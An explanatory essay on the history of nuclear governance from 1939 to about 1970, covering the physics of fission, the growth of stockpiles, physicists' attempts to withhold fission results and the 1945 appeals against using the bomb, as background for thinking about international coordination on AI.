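# Lessons from early nuclear governance for coordinating on AI: scientists' ethics, trust between states and one-sided restraint

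## What early nuclear governance was, and why people concerned with AI study it

Early nuclear governance was the effort by scientists and governments, between 1939 and about 1970, to restrain nuclear weapons. Physicists kept results out of journals, and some later petitioned their governments or refused weapons work. Britain, the United States and Canada made secret agreements. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed the dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority. Governments also halted their tests for a time without a treaty, and signed treaties in the 1960s. The results were uneven. By 1968 five states had the bomb and the two largest arsenals held about 39,000 warheads between them, but nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

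A growing number of people who write about AI are studying this period. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Much of what they find stems from nuclear physics, which limited what anyone could hope to control.

### Fission and the scarce ingredient

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons (the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus) and found barium among the products. Barium has about half the atomic weight of uranium, so this was very odd. Over Christmas the physicist Lise Meitner, a longtime collaborator of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, puzzled over the result with her nephew Otto Frisch. According to the American Physical Society's article *December 1938*, they realised that a uranium nucleus had split in two, a process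 called fission that physicists had thought impossible.

A splitting nucleus releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a burning carbon atom. It also emits two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain it.

A nuclear chain reaction can power a bomb because the number of fissions multiplies so quickly. If two neutrons from each fission each cause another, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight. After about eighty doublings, roughly a kilogram of uranium has split, which is close to the amount that split over Hiroshima. Each doubling takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second. If the lump of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape through the surface before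 they hit anything, and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is called the critical mass.

Most uranium is unsuitable for a bomb. Atoms of one element come in variants called isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. EBSCO's *Nuclear fission discovered* recounts how a team in the United States showed that the isotope uranium-235, not the more common uranium-238, was responsible for the fission they observed. Only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. A bomb-maker therefore needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and there are two ways to get it.

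One is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 from under one percent to something like 80 or 90 percent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry does little to separate them. The wartime American plants instead used the difference in their weights, which is a little over one percent. They bent beams of charged uranium atoms in huge magnets, and they pumped uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, because each pass enriched the gas only slightly.

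The other way is to make plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. A nuclear reactor runs a slow, controlled chain reaction in uranium. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the spare neutrons and turns over several days into plutonium-239, which fissions readily. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, workers can extract it chemically from the used fuel, but the fuel is so radioactive that they have to handle it by remote control from behind thick shielding. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

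Material was the bottleneck because both routes called for industrial plants on a scale that only a few governments could afford. Designing a bomb was difficult, but a few hundred good scientists and engineers could do it in one laboratory. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State took most of the money spent by the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Even so, the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives only two American weapons for 1945, nine for 1946 and 13 for 1947, though disorder in the bomb laboratories after the war also kept the numbers low. The bottleneck was lucky for anyone who wanted to restrain the bomb, because reactors are harder to move across borders than ideas, and inspectors can count what goes in and what comes out.

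### The timeline and the size of the race

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find the evidence of fission in Berlin |
| October 1939 | A US government committee on uranium first meets; its budget is $6,000 |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
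| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests the first full hydrogen bomb design |
| 22 November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first two-stage hydrogen bomb |
| 13 February 1960 | France tests its first atomic bomb |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a ban on all but underground tests |
| 16 October 1964 | China tests its first atomic bomb |
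| July 1968 | The non-proliferation treaty opens for signature |
| March 1970 | The non-proliferation treaty enters into force |

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which releases far more energy. Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union first had one. Vaynman and Williams (2005) write that both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs by 1953. The Soviet Union tested a device that drew part of its power from fusion in August of that year, but only its 1955 design could be scaled up to almost any explosive power.

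The numbers of weapons grew as follows. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | US warheads | Total US yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 15,153 | 6,129 |
| 1968 | 29,561 | 11,838 | 9,399 |

The American figures are official. The 1993 release covers the yields and the warhead counts up to 1961, and the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) covers the warhead counts after that. The Soviet figures are estimates by the independent analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. These estimates are good enough for orders of magnitude but little more. Even for Britain in 1965, the CNDP list gives 310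 warheads, while Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* gives 271.

The American arsenal of 1960 had the explosive yield of about a million 1945 bombs, at twenty kilotons each. The United States built at least 7,178 warheads that year, nearly twenty a day. Total yield then fell while the number of warheads kept rising, as smaller warheads replaced the giant bombs that aircraft carried. The American count peaked at 31,255 in 1967. The Soviet count kept climbing, and Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the world peak at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. They estimate that states have built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American or Soviet and Russian.

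In 1960 the United States had more than eleven warheads for every Soviet one, and it kept building. It did so partly because its armed services were rivals and partly because it feared what the Soviet Union might soon have.

### Some terms

In one version of this fear, which students of international relations call the security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they arm in turn. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. American officials regarded their atomic bombs as protection against a much larger Soviet army. Soviet leaders regarded the same bombs as a threat and hurried to match them, and the Soviet test of 1949 then pushed the United States towards the hydrogen bomb. Scholars disagree about how well the Cold War fits this pattern. The disagreement matters because restraint may calm a frightened opponent, but a state bent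 on expansion will arm whatever its rival does and may gain an advantage if that rival holds back.

Unilateral restraint means holding back from a weapon or technology without an agreement that binds rivals to do the same. In March 1958, for example, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests while the United States and Britain continued theirs. Reciprocal restraint means that each side keeps to a limit on condition that the others do too. The three countries did this in 1963, when they gave up tests in the air, under water and in space.

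Such an arrangement usually needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are keeping to it, such as inspections, sensors and satellites. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and quickly acquiring the capability it forbids. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The time a state needs to acquire the capability is called the breakout time, and the value of verification depends on it. If a state could use a civilian enrichment plant to produce enough uranium for a bomb in three weeks, an inspector who visited every three months would arrive too late, but if it needed two years, the same inspector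 would give other states plenty of warning.

### What restraint can aim at

People who argue over whether nuclear governance worked often have different goals in mind. Governance can try to restrain research, the building of weapons, their spread or their use, and a measure that succeeds at one of these may do nothing for the others.

Restraining research means slowing the growth of knowledge or keeping it secret, as some physicists tried to do in 1939 and 1940. This kind of restraint comes earliest and would prevent the most, but people must give something up while the danger is still a guess, and nobody can take back a result once it is out.

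Restraint on building covers whether a state makes nuclear weapons at all, how many it makes, and of what kind. The American dispute of 1949 over the hydrogen bomb was about building. Limits on testing are also a restraint on building, since a state that cannot test has trouble trusting a new design.

Spread means more states getting the bomb, and the non-proliferation treaty addresses this above all. State of the USA's *the state of our nuclear stock* describes the bargain behind it, in which the nuclear powers promise not to pass the weapons on and the other members get access to peaceful nuclear power. The nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament, but they were slow about it, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing for some sixteen years after the treaty took effect. Someone who cared only about spread could therefore judge the treaty a success, while someone who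 cared only about building could judge it a failure.

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki, but this is limited evidence that governance worked. Fear of retaliation, moral revulsion or, in some years, luck may explain it, and a treaty deserves no credit if the weapons would have gone unused without it.

### Why writers on AI turn to these years

Early nuclear governance interests people concerned with AI partly because a few people saw the bomb coming. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 without recognising it, and the American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear energy chronology* notes that most scientists then doubted that anyone could extract usable energy from the nucleus. Szilard was already worrying about bombs. For the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, specialists knew that such a weapon was possible in principle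 and had to decide what to do about it. Hatz finds that several AI studies concentrate on these years. Their writers expect much more powerful AI systems and think they are living in a similar period.

The technology was also dual-use, meaning that it promised great benefits as well as great harm. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this persuaded planners in the 1940s to look beyond a simple ban, which would have sacrificed the benefits. The planners had to look for rules that allowed reactors but prevented bombs, even though both used much the same material. People who hope for medicines from AI and fear weapons from it see a similar difficulty. They are also interested in the fissile material bottleneck, since some proposals would treat advanced computer chips as AI's equivalent, a scarce physical input that governments could track.

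Early nuclear governance also developed during a race. Britain and the United States feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other. In both periods, a government that wanted to hold back had to consider what its rival would do in the meantime. Hatz notes that most scholars reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many uses outside weapons. But AI competition raises a similar worry about falling behind.

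Finally, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as the future of AI looks to officials now. Several of the founders, she adds, thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. She is also wary of drawing tidy lessons from this history. When Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspection body, as a precedent. Röhrlich replies that the agency took more than a decade after the war to set up, and that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

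There are other reasons to be careful. Private companies develop most AI, whereas states owned the early nuclear programmes. The early nuclear age also happened only once, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that one large shock could have changed its course. They therefore advise readers to put less weight on how it ended than on how people at each point took in information, formed beliefs and made choices. They add that historians have written much more about the American side than about the Soviet one. This is a handicap because so much depended on what each government thought the other was doing.

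## The physicists' attempt to withhold fission results, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard proposed secrecy in nuclear physics years before fission was discovered. In 1934 he patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that leading British physicists were cool towards him. They suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and they found secrecy in science alien.

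They also thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he then imagined. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the researcher Katja Grace that the patent assumed a kind of reaction nobody had observed, and that Szilard's colleagues took him, "perhaps accurately", for a bit of a crank.

### The appeal of 1939

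Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, while living in New York. If a splitting uranium nucleus also released neutrons, a chain reaction was possible after all, and he wanted to keep that from the Germans. Enrico Fermi, by then at Columbia University, had had the same thought about a chain reaction, but he responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten percent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

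On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to try the same experiment. He raised the prospect of bombs, tentatively suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable if physicists in New York reached any agreement. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and said he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski heard nothing more for weeks and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. On 18 March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

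The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible (the true figure is about 2.5). They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued with Fermi for secrecy. Fermi said that this was a democracy, accepted the majority's view, and asked the journal to hold the papers. Then they learned of the French note, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, because otherwise Columbia would see his work without him seeing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

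While Pegram thought about it, Szilard and his friends put together most of an agreement. Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled the terms to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that the date of receipt secured their claim to a discovery, but the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A Washington group also studying neutrons from uranium agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb, or that anyone could hide it from the military if it did.

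The French cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported in February on the Washington group's neutrons. Szilard explained that those were delayed neutrons, which are emitted seconds after fission, and that the report had revealed nothing important. Joliot's final answer was "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." On 7 April his group sent an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April. Pegram, who did not know how many laboratories Szilard had persuaded, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia's papers came out as well. By Szilard's account, Pegram acted partly on a mistake. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and assumed they had leaked, but Szilard had told the man himself, under a promise of secrecy.

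In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and to start experimenting with uranium. In Germany, two groups of physicists wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office. Weart holds that the April paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, only a week after the paper appeared. That left little time for the paper to prompt the meeting, so the March note, which Szilard was already too late to stop, may also have contributed.

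### Why one laboratory was enough

Limiting warheads reduces the world's total even if only four out of five states do it, but a secret result becomes available to everybody once a single laboratory publishes it. Szilard's scheme therefore needed every capable group to join, and Joliot had several reasons not to.

One was priority, since scientists earn credit by being first and the French had learned from Fermi's letter that they had competition. They hoped to develop nuclear power for industry and feared that they would struggle to fund it if others published first. The cabled scheme formally protected their claim to a discovery, but a date in an editor's files would have done little to persuade a French funder before publication.

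They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. A second American news release, in March, had made things worse by wrongly describing the French discovery as confirmation of the Washington group's work, so to the physicists in Paris the Americans seemed to be asking for silence while taking the credit.

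Nobody could enforce the agreement either. Szilard's only means of pressure was to withhold Columbia's papers from Joliot while still reading Joliot's. This might have punished Joliot, but it could not have made his published results secret again, because German physicists also read *Nature*.

Finally, the two sides disagreed about the danger. The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but they expected power stations long before bombs. They pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and Weart notes that they were right to think such a bomb impractical. Nobody had yet thought seriously about separating uranium-235 in quantity, and plutonium was unknown. Ord, less charitably, says that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. Both explanations may be true, since either motive would lead to much the same behavior and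 a scientist can sincerely think a danger is remote while also badly wanting to publish.

### Breit's committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists continued. Szilard pressed the US government's new uranium committee for secrecy and suggested compensating young physicists for the papers they gave up. The only response, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

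Szilard had already begun keeping papers from publication, one at a time. In February he held back his own calculations, which indicated that a uranium and graphite reactor would probably work. When Fermi and the graduate student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would make what was later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

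He missed a paper in the *Physical Review* of 15 June, in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that uranium under neutron bombardment produces neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a better method, which was to review fission papers before journals printed them. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, and around the start of June he argued there for censorship. The council set up a committee on publications and put him in charge of its uranium subcommittee. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him their fission papers. The subcommittee's members read the papers by post, cleared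 the harmless ones and held back the rest, circulating them only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research.

| Finding | When | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Joliot's group published; Columbia followed |
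| Number of neutrons per fission | April 1939 | Joliot's group published |
| A uranium and graphite reactor should work | February 1940 | Szilard held it back |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons | Spring 1940 | Fermi held it back at Pegram's request |
| A reactor would make a new fissionable element | May 1940 | Turner held it back at Szilard's request |
| Neptunium | June 1940 | McMillan and Abelson published |
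| Plutonium | Winter 1940–41 | Glenn Seaborg's group submitted letters; the details stayed out of print until after the war |

The last row comes from a book review in the journal Inference.

Breit's scheme had several advantages over the one of 1939. He had to persuade only a handful of editors instead of every author, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. The request came from a national academy, and it applied within a single country, so no rival in Paris could undo it. The most important difference was that France was now collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The same letters would probably not have worked in April 1939.

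The neptunium paper points to a weakness that a committee could not fully fix. Breit had asked for papers on fission, so an author or editor who did not realize that a result was relevant to fission would have had no reason to send it.

The leak seems to have done little harm. According to Ord, Soviet physicists learned of plutonium only in 1943, through spies, and then went back to read the neptunium paper. German physicists worked out from theory in July 1940 that a reactor could make material for a bomb, so the silence about Turner's paper kept the idea from Germany for perhaps only two months.

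### The graphite measurement

The biggest claim for the campaign concerns graphite. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, which is almost pure carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce and in which deuterium, a rare heavy isotope, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Fermi and Anderson found in the spring of 1940 that carbon would work. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that it would not, and the German programme relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

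Bothe placed a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. According to the conventional account in *Piles of piles* (2020), he got about 35 centimetres, but the correct value was about 50. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, later blamed the error on air between the bricks.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstructed the experiment with modern simulations and found that Bothe had measured his graphite fairly well. Even one percent of air between the bricks would have more than doubled the absorption, and his data showed no such effect. The error came from boron in the graphite, which was the purest that Siemens made in quantity but still contained about seven boron atoms per million. A boron atom absorbs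 slow neutrons some 240,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so this trace was enough to more than double the absorption. Bothe tested for impurities by burning a sample and analysing the ash, but some of the boron escapes when graphite burns, and nobody understood how until the 1950s. He therefore attributed the boron's absorption to carbon.

Fermi's number would not have given the Germans usable graphite, which undermines the secrecy story. Park and colleagues put neutron absorption at about 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon, between 4.1 and 5.5 for the American samples, and 7.7 for the Siemens graphite. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, and those imports stopped in January 1940. The Americans owed most of their success to a low-boron coke from Pennsylvania.

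Fermi's measurements were also less reliable than the story implies. Park and colleagues show that both sides used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their absorption figures wrong by about a fifth. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, EPJ H's summary of this research, says that Fermi's tests of January 1941 were just as discouraging as Bothe's, and that graphite became practical only when the Americans found the Pennsylvania coke later that year.

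The Germans had other chances to learn the truth about graphite. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron within months, though Bothe apparently never heard of it directly. Ord, who otherwise accepts the older view that the Germans simply misjudged graphite, reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of it in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but nobody in Germany seems to have noticed.

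An American paper treating graphite as a serious option might still have led German physicists to look for a purer supply. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have provided a small amount in 1940, but that is weak evidence for a claim about the course of the war. British physicists, whom nobody was trying to mislead, also wrongly dismissed graphite until the Americans corrected them.

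### Flyorov's inference

The lack of published papers also hinted at secret research. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium occasionally splits without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to his work. He found none, and almost nothing on fission by well-known American physicists. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

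Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but Breit had barely started screening papers then, so 1942 is more plausible. Ord doubts that the United States had any realistic way of avoiding the problem. It could perhaps have kept printing harmless papers under famous names, though this would have taken up some of its scientists' scarce time.

How much Flyorov's letter achieved is unclear. The Soviet government expanded its nuclear work in 1942, but the letter was at most one of several reasons, because Soviet spies in Britain had been sending reports since 1941. The programme was also still small in 1943, when Ord counts only about 20 scientists in it.

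### Grace's study of Szilard

In 2015 Katja Grace published a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced the risk. Grace wanted to know whether this was true and whether it held lessons for AI. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews, including the one with Wellerstein. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions and cautions that nobody had independently vetted them.

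Szilard was better at predicting events than at changing them. He predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs might matter in the conflict with Germany. Grace could not tell whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and it did neither. His later campaign kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to withhold theirs. She thinks it probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things might have gone. But that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons, so the delay may not have mattered. This was a limited success at best, and the newer work on graphite makes it look even more limited.

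Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign mattered most for the system for screening papers, which grew by stages into the government secrecy of the Manhattan Project. That would have suited Szilard in 1940, because he wanted to keep the bomb from Germany and had no objection to the Allies building one. He asked other physicists to stop publishing but never to stop their experiments. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and the following February he threatened to publish his own reactor paper unless the government acted.

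## Scientists' ethical appeals, pledges and codes

By the spring of 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent the use of a weapon whose development he had helped start. Germany was collapsing, which removed his reason for wanting a bomb, and the United States was preparing to use it on Japan. Over the next two decades he and other scientists made many moral appeals about nuclear weapons, mostly to governments, which were free to ignore them. A few scientists instead made promises about their own work. They could keep such a promise whatever a government decided, but it would change little if others did the work instead.

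### The Franck Report

In early June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago wrote a secret report on what the bomb would mean after the war. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, chaired the group, which included Szilard. The laboratory, the part of the Manhattan Project that had built the first reactor, had finished its main job by then. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that the Chicago staff therefore had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was still building the bomb.

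In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued mostly from the danger of an arms race. They said secrecy could protect the United States for at most a few years, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic facts. The United States could not buy up the world's uranium either, because a country as big as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. A larger stockpile of weapons would not make it safe, since an enemy who expected to be outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The remaining option was an international agreement, which the committee thought other governments would want because their cities were just as vulnerable. It saw distrust as the only real obstacle.

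This is why the committee cared so much about how the world first learned of the bomb. A country that secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning would find it hard to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of the United Nations, which then mainly meant the countries allied against Germany and Japan. The United States could then offer to give up the bomb if other countries joined in supervising the technology. The committee did not rule out a later attack on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

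They also had an argument for readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. If a race was coming anyway, revealing the bomb would start it, so the United States should keep quiet and extend its lead. Both arguments counted against a surprise attack, but one supported a public demonstration and the other supported continued secrecy. Choosing between them required a forecast about diplomacy, which physicists were not especially qualified to make.

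They forecast the race itself well. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson ever read it. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

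The report from Franck's group also came late, after the government had already received the recommendation it opposed. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had recommended that the United States use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. *The Manhattan Project* says that Compton briefed his staff on the committee's findings the next day, which set off a flurry of activity in Chicago.

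### The Scientific Panel's reply

Stimson asked for the view of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, which consisted of Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They replied on 16 June with the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that their fellow scientists were divided, but they themselves leaned towards military use and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how the countries might cooperate. They also said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

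Frank von Hippel, a physicist and Franck's grandson, has since defended the proposed demonstration. In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), von Hippel and Yoshida point out that Franck wanted to impress future partners in an arms agreement, but the panel asked instead whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

A demonstration would also have been hard to arrange. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, left nothing to inspect, and might have blinded anyone watching. A bomb dropped on a forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have left burned and fallen trees over an area three kilometres across. Von Hippel and Yoshida think bombing a forest could possibly have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities. Officials at the time also worried that the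 bomb might fail during a demonstration, and they had very few to spare.

The panel's answer mattered a great deal politically because an official who wanted to go ahead could now say that the most senior scientists agreed with him. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June. Later accounts sometimes obscure the panel's support. The title of a 2020 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, fits Franck's committee well enough, but it doesn't fit the panel, which consisted of three Nobel laureates and the head of the bomb laboratory.

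### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July, Compton had the Chicago scientists polled. Section chiefs showed people five options, marked secret, and each voter put a number in an envelope (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*). According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), 150 of about 250 scientists answered.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way | 23 | 15% |
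| Military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could quote these numbers, since about 83 percent wanted some kind of demonstration first, but 87 percent chose an option that allowed full military use in the end. The most popular choice, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean a bomb on a remote naval base, but it could also be stretched to cover Hiroshima, which housed an army headquarters.

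Szilard had been trying to reach the president since the spring, when he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to pass it on, and Szilard then wrote a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated 3 July, flatly asked Truman not to use the bomb in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. In a letter sent with copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, Szilard noted that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*).

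Szilard softened the text to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms for Japan's surrender and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge.

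Leo Szilard's petition was dated 17 July, the day after the first test. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had insisted that it go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who sent it to Stimson's office only in August. An assistant filed it as secret. The order to attack had gone out on 25 July, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw the petition before Hiroshima.

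Secrecy also kept the number of signatures down. Groves had divided the work so that people knew only what their own jobs required, and many did not know they were making a bomb. The army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures until Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying such political pressure. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, later recalled feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", according to the museum's account of the report.

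A hearing probably would not have changed the decision. On 26 July the Allies publicly set out surrender terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration, without mentioning the emperor's future or the atomic bomb, and the Japanese government rejected them. Szilard would not have considered these terms detailed enough, but officials could have argued that they had roughly met his condition, which was easier to satisfy because he had weakened the petition to attract signatures.

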